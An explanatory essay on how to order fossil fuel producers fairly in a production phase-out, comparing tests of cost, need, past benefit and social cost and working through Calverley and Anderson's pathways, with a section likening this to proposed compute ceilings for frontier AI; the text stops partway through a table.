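# Which Producers Should Halt First: Fair Sequencing in Fossil Fuel Phase-Outs and in Limits on Frontier AI

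## Why the order of halting is a question of fairness

Equity-based sequencing uses tests of fairness, rather than cost or a common deadline, to decide in what order and how fast producers of something harmful should stop producing it. It appears mostly in proposals for ending the extraction of coal, oil and gas. There, rich producers with diversified economies usually stop first, while poorer producers that depend on the revenue get more time and some financial help. Muttitt and Kartha (2020), in *Countries need to phase out fossil fuels*, offer five principles for a fair phase-out and infer from them that wealthier countries should cut extraction fastest.

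Halting at the same time would harm some producers more than others. Muttitt and Kartha point out that Iraq relied on oil revenue to fund 90% of its public salaries and social benefits. Norway also sells a great deal of oil and gas, but it has put much of the proceeds into a sovereign wealth fund. If both countries closed their wells on the same day, Norway would have a hard budget problem, while Iraq might be unable to pay its teachers.

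A similar question arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because some people want to limit the computing power anyone may use to build them. The fossil fuel debate is covered first because it is older and its terms are worked out in more detail.

### Limiting what comes out of the ground

Governments can reduce carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by limiting demand or supply. Demand-side policies, such as carbon taxes, efficiency rules and subsidies for electric cars, reduce how much fuel people want to buy. Supply-side policies limit extraction, as when a government refuses licences for new oil fields or sets a closing date for its mines. The country that extracts a fuel is often not the country that burns it, and in national emissions accounts the carbon dioxide counts toward the country that burns it. An oil exporter can therefore meet a strict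 emissions target at home while pumping more oil every year.

International climate law has worked almost entirely on the demand side. Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia (2026), in *Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out*, find no provision in either of the main climate treaties that directly requires a state to produce less fossil fuel. The yearly UN climate conferences (COPs) have moved towards the subject slowly. In Glasgow in 2021 governments agreed to speed up a "phase-down" of coal power without carbon capture, after dropping the stronger word "phase-out", and in Dubai in 2023 they mentioned fossil fuels as a whole. The November 2026 conference in Antalya ended with no agreed cover decision, and according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* the final text did not mention fossil fuels at all. (The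 initiative campaigns for a production treaty, so it has a stake in describing the talks as a failure.)

The case for adding a supply limit is partly about accountability. Muttitt and Kartha argue that governments hide behind the global temperature target and leave the cuts to others, while their combined extraction plans far exceed what the target allows. A production limit would give each producer its own amount or deadline to meet. Few advocates want it to replace demand policy. Michael Poland, the treaty initiative's campaign director, told *Sierra* magazine in *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?* that the world has to cut both supply and demand.

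If one producer stops alone and demand stays the same, the price rises a little and producers elsewhere sell more, which offsets part of the cut. Bouwer and colleagues report that treaty advocates worry about this displacement of production to states outside the coalition. A producer deciding when to stop therefore has to consider what other producers do, and an agreement among them has to address the order in which they stop.

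### The carbon budget

The carbon budget makes the order of halting a problem of division. This budget is the total carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. Warming depends roughly on the accumulated total, so the year a particular tonne is emitted and whose well it comes from matter much less.

The remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious goal, is now very small. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts it at 150 billion tonnes of CO2. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil sources and the rest from land use such as deforestation. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. By comparison, the *Summary for Policymakers* from the IPCC,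 the UN's climate science panel, estimates that people emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019.

If a producer's fuels release one billion tonnes a year when customers burn them, one more year of production uses up about eight days' worth of global emissions at the current rate. To keep total emissions the same, other producers must together give up a billion tonnes. Studies that Bouwer and colleagues cite find that 58% of oil, 56% of fossil gas and 89% of coal must stay unextracted to keep within the 1.5°C budget, but these percentages don't specify which producers must leave their fuel in the ground.

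Nothing currently enforces the carbon budget, so an extra year of extraction today mostly harms the climate and only partly reduces other producers' sales. One producer's extraction will reduce what others can extract by the same amount only once states agree to treat the budget as a ceiling. The 1.5°C budget itself may soon be obsolete. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of that limit "inevitable". A higher temperature limit would have a larger budget, but that budget would still have to be divided among producers. Nor can producers count on removing the excess carbon from the air later. The Global Carbon Project finds that carbon removal, excluding forests and other conventional methods, currently offsets less than thirty minutes of a year's fossil emissions.

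### Two ways to divide what is left

The simplest rule for dividing a fixed total is grandfathering, which allots future shares in proportion to present or past shares. It is attractive because the figures already exist, nobody has to agree on a theory of justice, and the most powerful producers have the least to complain about. The usual objection is that it rewards whoever took the most before the limit.

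A toy example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose two producers have 50 units left to extract between them. A rich one extracts 9 units a year and a poor one extracts 1. Grandfathering gives them 45 and 5, so at their present rates both finish after five years. If the rich producer instead stops two years earlier, it uses 27 units and leaves 23 for the poor producer, which can extract for 23 years in total, 18 more than under grandfathering.

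That result depends on the poor producer being small. If the rich country instead extracts 1 unit a year and the poor one 9, and the rich country stops immediately, the poor country's five years become about five and a half. Sequencing can give dependent producers a great deal of extra time or almost none, depending on how much of the world's production is in rich countries.

Grandfathering can also come about without anyone choosing it. Economic models of a phase-out are typically designed to find the cheapest path, which means leaving expensive reserves in the ground and blocking new projects before closing old ones. Bouwer and colleagues object that such models reinforce a status quo in which "current producers phase out last". Strictly speaking, this is not grandfathering, since shares are allocated by cost and not by past output, but the effect may be much the same for a country that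 discovered its oil late and has built nothing yet. Pye and colleagues, whose work Bouwer and colleagues discuss, built a redistribution mechanism into a global energy model but ended up sceptical of the economic, ethical and practical case for using one.

Climate law has a different starting point, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states must act, but those with more responsibility for the problem and more capability to deal with it must do more, and sooner. The standard wording is in Article 3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). Under it, parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so "the developed country Parties should take the lead in combating climate change". Under the article's next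 paragraph, parties should give full consideration to countries, especially developing ones, that would otherwise carry a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". As background, the preamble records that the largest share of past and current emissions had come from developed countries.

The convention's wording gives a direction but not a schedule. The verb is "should", and the convention covers climate change in general without specifying who closes which mine. Its drafters also had emitters in mind more than extractors, and these can be different countries. Japan burns a lot of fossil fuel but extracts very little, so a rule about production would hardly affect it, whatever its responsibility for emissions.

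Bouwer and colleagues want to build a phase-out regime on the principle, but they concede that there is no consensus on what "responsibilities" or "capabilities" means for extraction. Responsibility might mean fault for causing the problem, or a duty to lead because a country has already had its share of the benefit. They prefer the second reading, partly because extraction often enriches foreign companies more than the country that owns the oil. They also doubt that states can be left to decide their own contributions, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Because oil fields and mines run for decades, they think the regime has to settle each state's contribution in advance, even though some large producers may then refuse to join.

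A state that refused to halt would have some legal support. States hold permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, a principle that newly independent countries fought for after colonial rule. This does not entitle a state to ignore the harm its extraction does elsewhere. But a poor country with untapped gas can appeal both to its sovereignty and to its lesser responsibility, so it is hard to tell it to stop on the same day as the countries that industrialised two centuries earlier.

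The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty initiative is an alliance of states and campaign groups. According to Amnesty International's *The age of fossil fuels must end* (2026), it wants a binding agreement that ends the expansion of coal, oil and gas, funds a fair shift to renewable energy and winds down existing production, with wealthy countries leading and supporting the rest. In November 2026, the initiative counted 30 countries developing such a treaty. They do not yet have a formal mandate to negotiate one. The initiative's *COP31* page presents that mandate as a goal for a process whose next conference is in July 2027.

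### Computing power as the thing to limit

Some people propose supply limits for frontier AI as well. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training AI models above a certain size by controlling access to the necessary chips. They worry that very capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could escape human control. They argue that most current rules govern how people use AI once it exists, which may be too late.

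Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. Training compute is the total number of those operations, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. Regulatory proposals often include a first ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for a single training run and a threshold of 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster running perfectly at that speed would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters are slower because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

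Al Ramiah and colleagues favour regulating compute rather than the dangerous abilities themselves because, they argue, nobody can measure the abilities well enough. Tests of a finished model can look for known dangers but will miss failures that nobody has thought of. Compute is a number that a regulator can check before the model exists. It also has a physical supply chain. Advanced chips go from a factory to a buyer and then to a data centre, and at each of these points a government can count them or refuse a licence. In this respect chips are a bit like oil, which is also easier to control at the well than at the exhaust pipe.

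The weak point of a compute ceiling is that compute is only a proxy for ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that computing power for the top models had grown about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or roughly 4.5 times a year. But training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. A ceiling meant to hold ability constant therefore has to keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. They admit that the choice of tests for this needs more research. Limits on oil do not have this problem, since a barrel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide no matter who burns it or when.

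Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on arms control, including the nuclear non-proliferation regime and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Applying the fairness tests for fossil fuels to AI is an analogy rather than part of an existing plan, and the analogy is loose in at least one important way. A ceiling on each training run does not create a shared budget, because one company can train a model just below the ceiling without preventing others from doing the same. A worldwide quota on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also include among their tools, is much closer to the carbon case because somebody has to decide who gets the chips. Dividing them by present holdings would be ordinary grandfathering.

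The other big difference is that many of the producers that would suffer most from the end of oil are poor, whereas the states and firms that lead in AI are wealthy. A limit on everyone might give those leaders an advantage that nobody else could ever overcome. If governments treated AI the way the fair phase-out proposals treat fossil fuels, who would have to halt first? And would the less advanced states and firms agree to halt as well?

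## The tests for who should stop first

Proposals for ordering fossil fuel producers mostly rely on one of four tests: what the fuel costs to produce, how badly the country needs the income, how much it has already gained from extraction, and how much stopping would harm its people. Canada would stop early under all four, because its oil is expensive, its people are rich, it has extracted for a long time, and oil adds very little to its public budget. For other producers, the order depends heavily on the test. Saudi Arabia has very cheap oil that supplies most of its government's revenue, so it would stop late if the test is production cost or social harm, but early if it is need or past benefit. Mozambique is poor, which gives it a strong claim to keep producing based on need, but it has barely begun to extract its gas, so stopping now would take away little that it already has.

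### Lowest production cost

The simplest rule is that the cheapest producers continue and the most expensive ones stop. Muttitt and Kartha's *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2020) rejects this rule but gives two arguments for it. Markets would settle the order, so governments would not have to negotiate it. Energy would also stay cheaper, which matters most to poor households because they spend the largest share of their income on it.

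Their main objection is that production cost leaves out much of the cost of stopping. The price of coal does not include the cost of retraining miners, and the price of oil does not include the cost of replacing the revenue that pays a country's nurses. *Transitioning away from fossil fuels in a just, orderly and equitable manner* (Muttitt and Winkler, 2026) cites an estimate that nine highly vulnerable states could lose more than 60% of their total government revenue if demand falls at a moderate pace and the cheapest suppliers serve the remaining demand. Even the cheapest producers in the Middle East would suffer, because they would sell at a lower price.

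The tests of cost and fairness sometimes give the same answer about who should stop first. Muttitt and Winkler count the United States and Canada among the high-cost oil producers, and both are rich countries that hardly depend on oil revenue. The two tests conflict when a poor country's fuel is expensive to extract. Muttitt and Kartha cite Lenferna's *Can we equitably manage the end of the fossil fuel era?* (2018) for the point that favouring poor countries often conflicts with efficiency, and give Tanzania as an example. Most of its gas would be worth extracting only at an oil price above $125 a barrel, so a right to extract it might be worth very little.

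Ranking producers by cost would also fail to spare every poor exporter, because so much fuel must stay in the ground. Armstrong's *Decarbonisation and World Poverty* starts from an estimate that two thirds of proven reserves must stay unused by 2050 even for a 2°C limit. Muttitt and Kartha accept some inefficiency for the sake of fairness. Under their approach, a cheap field off Norway might close before a more expensive one off Nigeria. They think this is tolerable because markets have already selected the fields now operating, and they are not proposing to open expensive new ones.

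### Coal first, from rich to poor

Collier and Venables (2014), in *Closing coal*, propose an order meant to be both efficient and fair. Governments would close the world's coal mines directly, in sequence, with rich countries going before poor ones. They single out coal because it emits a lot of carbon dioxide, pollutes the places around it, and earns low rents (profits above the cost of production) for its value. World Bank estimates reported by Muttitt and Winkler put coal rents at about 0.3% of world output, against 1.4% for oil. Closing a coal mine therefore sacrifices relatively little public income for the carbon it saves.

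Collier and Venables also see political advantages. Coal closure involves relatively few players, and anyone can see whether a mine has closed. They suggest the right sequence could create the "moral force" for collective action, presumably because it is hard to ask India to close mines while Germany keeps its own open.

An order of closure that is fair for coal alone can be unfair across coal, oil and gas, because countries use very different fuels. About 80% of coal is burned in the country that mined it, and high-income countries account for 17% of coal use, compared with 52% of oil and 62% of gas. Even if rich countries close their coal mines first, a programme that deals with coal before oil and gas will put a heavier burden on China, India and South Africa than on countries that have already moved on to gas. Price and Pye make this objection in *For developing world to quit coal, rich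 countries must eliminate oil and gas faster* (2023), and Muttitt and Winkler also want faster cuts in oil and gas to balance the burden.

### Development need and past benefit

The philosopher Simon Caney gives the main statement of the need test in *Climate change, equity, and stranded assets* (2016), which he wrote for the charity Oxfam America. He argues that the least developed countries have a special claim to whatever fuel the world can still safely extract. Extraction can help people out of poverty by supplying energy at home and revenue from exports. Caney would measure need with the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

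Caney qualifies this conclusion. A poor country may be able to get its energy from the sun or from rivers, so the need for energy does not by itself justify drilling. The need for revenue is a better argument, but compensation for leaving the fuel in the ground could meet that need too. Any right to extract would be temporary, because every country has to leave fossil fuels eventually. A country with other energy sources or other goods to export also has a weaker claim than an equally poor country without them. The Center for Global Development's *Oxfam America* (2016) supports Caney's priority for poor sellers but separates selling fuel from using it. Poor countries might have priority as exporters and still treat fossil fuels as a last resort for their own power stations.

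Caney's other main criterion is history. Climate ethics usually counts past emissions, but he adapts the idea to producers in two ways. In the first version, the more a country has extracted, the weaker its claim to extract more. In the second, the more it has benefited from extraction, the weaker its claim to future benefits. He leans towards the second because it avoids two familiar objections, that people alive today are not responsible for what earlier generations extracted and that those generations may not have known about the harm. People in rich countries still benefit from that extraction even if both objections are right.

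If two countries extract the same amount and one wastes the money, counting benefits makes the wasteful one seem to deserve more, because it has benefited less. Caney therefore counts a country's opportunity to benefit instead of the benefit it obtained. He also suggests disregarding whatever a country needed to reach a decent minimum standard of living. Bouwer and colleagues likewise want to assess gross benefit, since what a state does with its revenue depends on its own choices. They add, however, that former colonies with weak institutions did not control everything that happened to them.

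A more basic problem for the need test is that there may now be too little carbon budget left to distribute. *Who should sell the last of the fossil fuels* (Morrissey, 2016) also argues for considering fairness in this decision. Muttitt and Kartha report Morrissey's observation that the reserves of countries with an HDI below 0.7 roughly equalled the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Those countries could extract all of their reserves only if every other country, including Gabon, Ecuador, Mongolia and Iran, stopped immediately.

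The carbon budget has shrunk a lot since then. Muttitt and Kartha put the carbon dioxide from fuels extracted in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 9.2 billion tonnes a year, and from fuels extracted elsewhere at 25.3 billion. At those rates, the 150 billion tonnes now left for 1.5°C would last all producers a little over four years. If every OECD producer stopped tomorrow, it would last the others about six. These estimates are generous because they ignore emissions from cement and deforestation. The OECD is also only a rough stand-in for rich producers, since it leaves out the Gulf states. Stopping the rich first is still fairer than the reverse, but it does not leave enough of the budget for poor countries to build new oil industries that run for 30 or 40 years.

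### Lowest social cost

Muttitt and Kartha draw on parts of these approaches. They keep the economists' aim of minimising cost, but they count the harm to workers and public services as part of it. They also keep Caney's concern for countries' different circumstances, without trying to give each poor country a share of the remaining fuel. The result is five principles:

1. The world winds down extraction fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C.
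2. Governments provide a just transition for workers and communities, with new jobs, retraining, protected incomes and a say in the plans.
3. Extraction ends sooner where local people bear its harms without sharing its benefits, and governments reform or stop it immediately where it violates people's rights.
4. Extraction falls fastest where stopping has the least social cost.
5. Those most able to pay carry the largest share of the costs.

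The order of halting comes mainly from the fourth principle, which has two parts. Dependence is how much of a producer's jobs, public revenue, exports or income comes from extraction. Transition capacity is the wealth and institutions it has for absorbing the loss. A country can be rich and heavily dependent, or poor and hardly dependent at all, so the two need separate measures. Combined with the fifth principle, they give four kinds of treatment:

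| | Little dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich** | Stops fastest and helps pay for others (Canada) | Gets more time but no outside money (Saudi Arabia) |
| **Poor** | Can stop fairly fast if others help pay (Mozambique) | Gets the most time and the most help (South Sudan) |

The global pace of the phase-out comes before the question of who should stop first. Muttitt and Kartha concede that a fast transition hurts people we can identify, while nobody can identify the future victims of climate change. But those victims will be far more numerous, and the damage may be irreversible. Societies also have more experience with closing industries than with failing harvests. Muttitt and Kartha therefore treat hardship among miners as a reason to spend more on helping them, not as a reason to slow the phase-out.

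The third principle can conflict with the ranking. Nigeria, as a dependent country, would get extra time, but oil pollution and gas flaring in the Niger Delta have damaged people's health for decades, and the authorities have often responded to protests with violence. Some of its wells might have to close long before the country as a whole is ready. In California, campaigners have asked the state to begin with wells within 2,500 feet of homes, schools and hospitals.

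A region's place in the ranking also depends on whether it is compared with regions in its own country or abroad. Appalachia depends on coal much more than the rest of the United States does, so it might reasonably move more slowly than other American regions. But Muttitt and Kartha expect it to move faster than similar regions elsewhere, because the United States is very wealthy and can pay for its transition.

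### Why the tests for emissions do not carry over

The climate convention's tests are responsibility (in practice, roughly what a country has emitted) and capability (roughly its income per person). Muttitt and Kartha give three comparisons to show why these are not enough to decide who should stop extracting first.

Moving coal miners into other jobs is a much larger task for China than for Germany. Germany had about 15,000 coal miners, or 0.03% of its workforce, and China had 5.2 million, or 0.6%. If each country can move the same share of its workforce into other jobs every year, China needs twenty times as long. The miners' wages came to 0.03% of GDP in Germany and 0.5% in China, so Germany also had about sixteen times the resources relative to the cost of helping them. A test based on income or past emissions would probably put Germany first too, but it could badly understate the gap.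 The factor of twenty is rough because it assumes equal yearly shares and uses national averages, even though mining matters much more in Lusatia or Shanxi than in the rest of either country. Muttitt and Kartha defend the national comparison on the grounds that national governments should help their mining regions.

Canada can phase out oil faster than Oman, but a capability test would wrongly treat them alike because their incomes per person are similar. Oil provided a negligible share of Canada's public revenue and more than 70% of Oman's, so the rest of Canada's economy can support the state.

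Counting jobs alone would understate a country's dependence on oil and gas, because the industry employs few people directly. In Algeria it employed about 3% of the workforce but supplied 34% of government revenue. Muttitt and Kartha estimate that this revenue paid the salaries of a further 14% of the workforce.

The tests conflict most awkwardly for Chad and Mozambique. Chad had been extracting oil for fifteen years while Mozambique was only starting on its gas, so Chad had more responsibility for past extraction. But Chad got a quarter of its public budget from oil and would find it harder to stop. Chad would stop first if responsibility decided the order, but Muttitt and Kartha base it on how much social disruption stopping would cause, which puts Mozambique first.

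This is harsh on Mozambique. The International Monetary Fund projected in 2019 that gas would supply half of the country's public revenue in the 2030s. Muttitt and Kartha would support the workers already building the gas projects, but would not compensate the country for the revenue it would give up. They argue that rich countries owe Mozambique as much as they owe any other poor, formerly colonised country, and that having gas doesn't entitle it to more. That seems right about compensation. But Chad still gets extra time because it has already extracted oil, which looks a bit like grandfathering. Caney's benefit test would favour Mozambique instead.

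The social cost test only partly resembles grandfathering, though. Grandfathering would leave the United States with one of the largest shares, while the social cost test would make it one of the first to stop, because it produces a lot but depends little on that production.

### Why dependent countries need time as well as money

Dependence varies widely between countries, according to Muttitt and Winkler's figures. Oil and gas supplied more than 20% of government revenue in 22 countries in 2021, and more than 50% in about ten of them. The share was 58% in Saudi Arabia, 88% in Iraq and 97% in Libya, but below 2% in the United States and Canada. About 20 countries got more than half of their export earnings from oil and gas. But coal makes up a major share of exports only in Mongolia, at around half.

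Muttitt and Kartha argue that compensation cannot replace time, because money cannot create a new economy on demand. Workers need years to learn new trades, and new companies need years to become competitive. Among the Gulf producers, diversification did not generally go faster when oil revenue was plentiful. An economist might still propose that governments close the wells in whatever order is cheapest and compensate the losers, but on this argument Iraq would need more time even if it received as much money as its oil used to bring in.

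Muttitt and Winkler partly explain why oil-dependent economies struggle to diversify. A large oil industry pushes up the exchange rate and draws in workers and capital, which makes it harder for other exporters to compete (economists call this Dutch disease). People who live on oil money tend to oppose reforms that would reduce it, and governments lose interest in diversifying when oil prices are high. A large compensation payment might have some of the same effects, since it too would bring a lot of foreign currency into an economy with few other exports.

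Of 35 major oil exporters in the 1970s, only eleven had reduced their dependence on oil forty years later, some of them only slightly. Saudi Arabia raised the non-oil share of its exports from 2% in 1974 to 14% in 2014. Indonesia did much better, but still took thirty years, from 1970 to 2000, to cut oil's share of exports from 50% to about 15%. These figures may overstate the time a country needs to diversify, because most of these governments expected to go on selling oil and had little reason to hurry. Indonesia and Dubai, which were among the countries that succeeded, were both running out of oil.

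Poor producers still need financial help. Muttitt and Kartha think the carbon budget is so small that poor, dependent countries will have to move faster than they could manage alone, however quickly the rich stop. Muttitt and Winkler warn that some of them may not be able to make the transition at all without outside support. Many spend much of their government budgets on debt and pay far more than rich countries for new loans.

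"More time" in these proposals means a slower decline that begins now. Suppose a government has 25 years to replace oil revenue that makes up half of its budget. If it starts at once, it has to replace two percentage points of the budget each year, but if it waits ten years, that rises to 3.3 points. New fields opened during the wait would also deepen its dependence by adding workers, debts and political interests that make oil harder to leave later. Muttitt and Winkler therefore recommend that every country, including poor ones, stop building new fossil fuel projects.

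They think this is also in the interest of would-be producers such as Namibia and Tanzania. Getting from a licence to the first oil or gas commonly takes fifteen years or more, and meaningful revenue comes later still, when demand may have fallen. Norway did well partly because it developed its oil slowly and built up skills and institutions along the way. A country starting now has to either develop too fast to do the same or start selling after demand has fallen.

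### Deriving the order from existing law

All of this is moral argument, and a state that disagrees can ignore it. Bouwer and colleagues try to derive the order from existing international law. They begin with sovereignty over natural resources, which they say obliges a state to use its resources for the wellbeing of its people and to take account of other states and future generations. They add the principle of equitable utilisation, under which a state using a resource should leave others a reasonable share. They also draw on the duty to prevent serious environmental harm across borders. The International Court of Justice confirmed in July 2025 that this duty applies to climate change, and that what it requires of a state depends partly on the state's capabilities.

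The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities also supports staggering these obligations. Bouwer and colleagues conclude that states with advanced economies or high historical emissions may have to phase out production sooner and help others follow. The principle of non-regression would stop states from going back on their commitments.

Bouwer and colleagues divide capability into a country's ability to phase out its own production and its ability to pay for others. Muttitt and Kartha similarly separate who stops fastest from who pays. But Bouwer and colleagues also count a country's need for fossil fuels in its own energy supply, which Muttitt and Kartha mostly leave to the rules on emissions. A country that burns its own coal and exports none might therefore get more time under the legal approach.

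The law seems to support staggering in general better than it supports any particular ranking. Equitable utilisation developed around resources that states share, such as rivers and fisheries, but an oil field inside one country's borders is not shared in that way. The atmosphere is, which is presumably why the principle seems relevant. *A Fair Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Is Feasible* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong legal case for phasing out fossil fuels, but acknowledges that the court did not announce a simple universal ban on production. The court said that a state may break the law by failing to protect the climate, including through the licences and subsidies it grants.

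Legal principles can also lead to different conclusions. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues want the phase-out to be fastest where responsibility and capacity are greatest, and support to be greatest where vulnerability and dependence are highest. Taken literally, this would have Saudi Arabia stop quickly and receive outside help, the opposite of what Muttitt and Kartha recommend. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues probably don't intend this either, since elsewhere they direct support towards developing states with less capacity. Still, the result depends heavily on whether dependent countries should be given more time or more money.

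### Who gets the money

Every test that treats countries as units assumes that a country's people share in its gains and losses, but often they don't. Caney accepts that his argument fails unless extraction helps the needy rather than enriching political and economic elites. But he does not think a people should lose their claim because their government is bad, since that would punish them for rulers they may not have chosen. He would rather reform the government, though he recognises that oil revenue may make reform harder.

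Foreign companies also make it harder to tell who has benefited from production. Bouwer and colleagues contrast two common kinds of contract. In a production-sharing agreement, the state usually keeps ownership of the oil. In a concession, a private company holds the rights and pays royalties or taxes, and much of the profit may leave the country. A benefit test based only on where the wells are would then assign responsibility to the wrong party. Consumer countries gain too. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, estimates that governments in consuming countries took 46% of the price of a litre of fuel in 2024, while crude oil accounted for 33%, out of which producers still had to cover their costs. OPEC has an interest in making this point, but its estimate suggests that past benefit is hard to infer from the location of oil fields.

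The social cost test is less vulnerable to this problem. Muttitt and Kartha describe Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s, when oil revenue paid for Saddam Hussein's wars and the best healthcare system in the region. It is very hard to say whether Iraqis gained overall, but much easier to identify who would lose their salary if the revenue stopped. A government could exploit this by citing its nurses' salaries while most of the extra income went elsewhere. Extra time is therefore easier to justify if the government has to show how it is using that time.

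### Rich countries that depend on oil and gas

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, a very wealthy gas exporter, are hard cases. Muttitt and Kartha would give such countries more time than Canada but no money from abroad, because even rich countries diversify slowly and a sudden stop would hurt ordinary people. Muttitt and Winkler agree that outside support would be hard to justify, and note that some of these states have large sovereign wealth funds.

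The social cost test is probably least attractive when applied to Gulf producers, which have benefited enormously from oil and have had decades to prepare. If more dependent countries get more time, a government that fails to diversify gets a later deadline than one that succeeds. Caney faces a similar problem with the HDI, since a country that develops successfully weakens its own claim. He responds that assessors should consider the opportunities a country had as well as the level it reached. The same correction would help here, since a rich state's extra time could depend on what it could have done with its revenue as well as on how dependent it still is. Muttitt and Kartha do not go that far, but they want to keep some notion of responsibility for past extraction, to distinguish a country that restricts its production from a free-rider that carries on.

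### Sovereignty over resources

Sovereignty doesn't help decide which producers should stop first, because Norway and Canada have the same right to their oil as Nigeria. A producer could still invoke that right to reject all four tests, but Muttitt and Kartha, citing Armstrong, argue that a state that floods its neighbours interferes with their sovereignty too.

Sovereignty might instead support a claim to compensation. Ecuador sought this when it offered to leave an oil field untouched in return for half of the oil's value. Muttitt and Kartha think this could not work worldwide. Paying every owner for unextracted fuel would create a "shadow virtual oil industry", in which vast sums changed hands but nobody received any oil. It would also send the most money to the countries with the most valuable reserves, whether or not they were poor. Muttitt and Kartha would rather fund the transition,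 including retraining workers and building new industries. That is cheaper and better aimed at need, but it offers much less to a government that has large reserves and few workers to retrain.

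## From tests to end dates for each producer

The fairness tests can put Canada ahead of Iraq, but they don't determine when either country should close its last well. To set a date, someone also has to decide how much oil and gas the world can still burn and choose a rule for dividing it. Calverley and Anderson (2022), in *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets*, did this for 88 countries that produce almost all of the world's oil and gas. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, commissioned the work.

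In Calverley and Anderson's central case, which aims for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the richest producers stop by 2034 and the poorest by 2050. The dates are meant as illustrations, not as a schedule for any particular country. The method is simple enough to check by hand, so a reader can fairly easily see how much of the result comes from the carbon budget and how much from Calverley and Anderson's choices.

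### How much oil and gas is left to divide

Calverley and Anderson start from the IPCC's estimate that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 and keep that 50% chance. They subtract 78.5 billion tonnes for emissions in 2020 and 2021. They subtract another 60 billion for cement, because the chemical reaction that makes it releases CO2 whatever fuel heats the kiln. That leaves about 361 billion tonnes for fossil fuels from January 2022. They assume that forests will absorb as much CO2 over the century as deforestation releases. They add nothing for technologies that might later remove CO2 from the air, partly because they expect any such removal to be needed to offset emissions from farming.

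Calverley and Anderson next subtract coal's emissions from the carbon budget. They assume the fastest decline they think feasible, with developed countries ending coal production by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. This uses 145 billion tonnes of the budget and leaves about 215 billion for oil and gas, or 9.9 years of output at the 2018 rate. They also cap coal's share of the budget at 41%, its share of emissions in 2018, because a larger share would leave less for oil and gas. Developing countries mine 72% of the world's coal, so the burden of the rapid phase-out falls mostly on them, but a slower one would have given poor oil exporters less time to end their own production.

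### Ranking producers by their income without oil

Calverley and Anderson combine wealth and dependence, which Muttitt and Kartha measure separately, into one number. They take GDP per person, adjusted for local prices, and subtract the share that comes from oil and gas. The remainder is roughly the income a country could use to pay for its transition once that revenue stops.

Oil and gas make up half of Saudi Arabia's economy, so without them its income per person falls from $49,216 to $24,608. Iraq's falls from $11,379 to $3,983. Qatar's falls by 40% but is still $57,065, slightly more than Norway's.

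They then sort the countries into five groups. The average of this figure across all producers separates the groups that give up some of their budget from those that receive it. The other boundaries are the median, a poverty line of $7,500, and a gap in the ranking between Israel and Estonia.

| Group | Some members | Share of world output | Average income without oil and gas | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
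| 1 (richest) | United States, Canada, Norway, Qatar | 35% | $50,495 | 83% of giving |
| 2 | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | 30% | $27,753 | 17% of giving |
| 3 | China, Brazil, Mexico | 11% | $17,086 | 14% of receiving |
| 4 | Iran, Algeria, Indonesia | 13% | $10,230 | 34% of receiving |
| 5 (poorest) | Iraq, Nigeria, India | 11% | $3,605 | 53% of receiving |

The weights are based on how far each group's average is from the mean of the five group averages, which is $21,834. Group 1 is $28,661 above the mean and Group 2 is $5,919 above it, for a total of $34,580. Group 1 accounts for 83% of that total, so its weight is 83%. The same calculation for the groups below the mean gives the weights for receiving.

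### Moving a fifth of the rich producers' budget

Each group starts with a grandfathered share of the 215 billion tonnes, based on its 2018 output and equal to 9.9 years of production. Calverley and Anderson then transfer 20% of the combined budget of Groups 1 and 2 to the other three groups.

World oil and gas output is about 21.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year (215 divided by 9.9). Groups 1 and 2 produce 65% of it, so they start with 140 billion tonnes, and a fifth of that is 28 billion. The weights of 83 and 17 mean that Group 1 gives up about 4.8 years of production for every year Group 2 gives up. One year of Group 2's output is 6.5 billion tonnes and 4.8 years of Group 1's is 36.5 billion, for a total of 43 billion. To reach 28 billion, Group 2 gives up 0.65 of a year and Group 1 3.1 years.

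Group 5 gets 53% of the 28 billion tonnes, or 14.8 billion. Its output is 2.4 billion tonnes a year, so this is enough for another 6.2 years of production. The table compares the results of this calculation with the published ones.

| Group | Years of output at the start | After the transfer, recalculated | After the transfer, published | Cut in output by 2030 | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
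| 1 (richest) | 9.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 74% | 2034 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 43% | 2039 |
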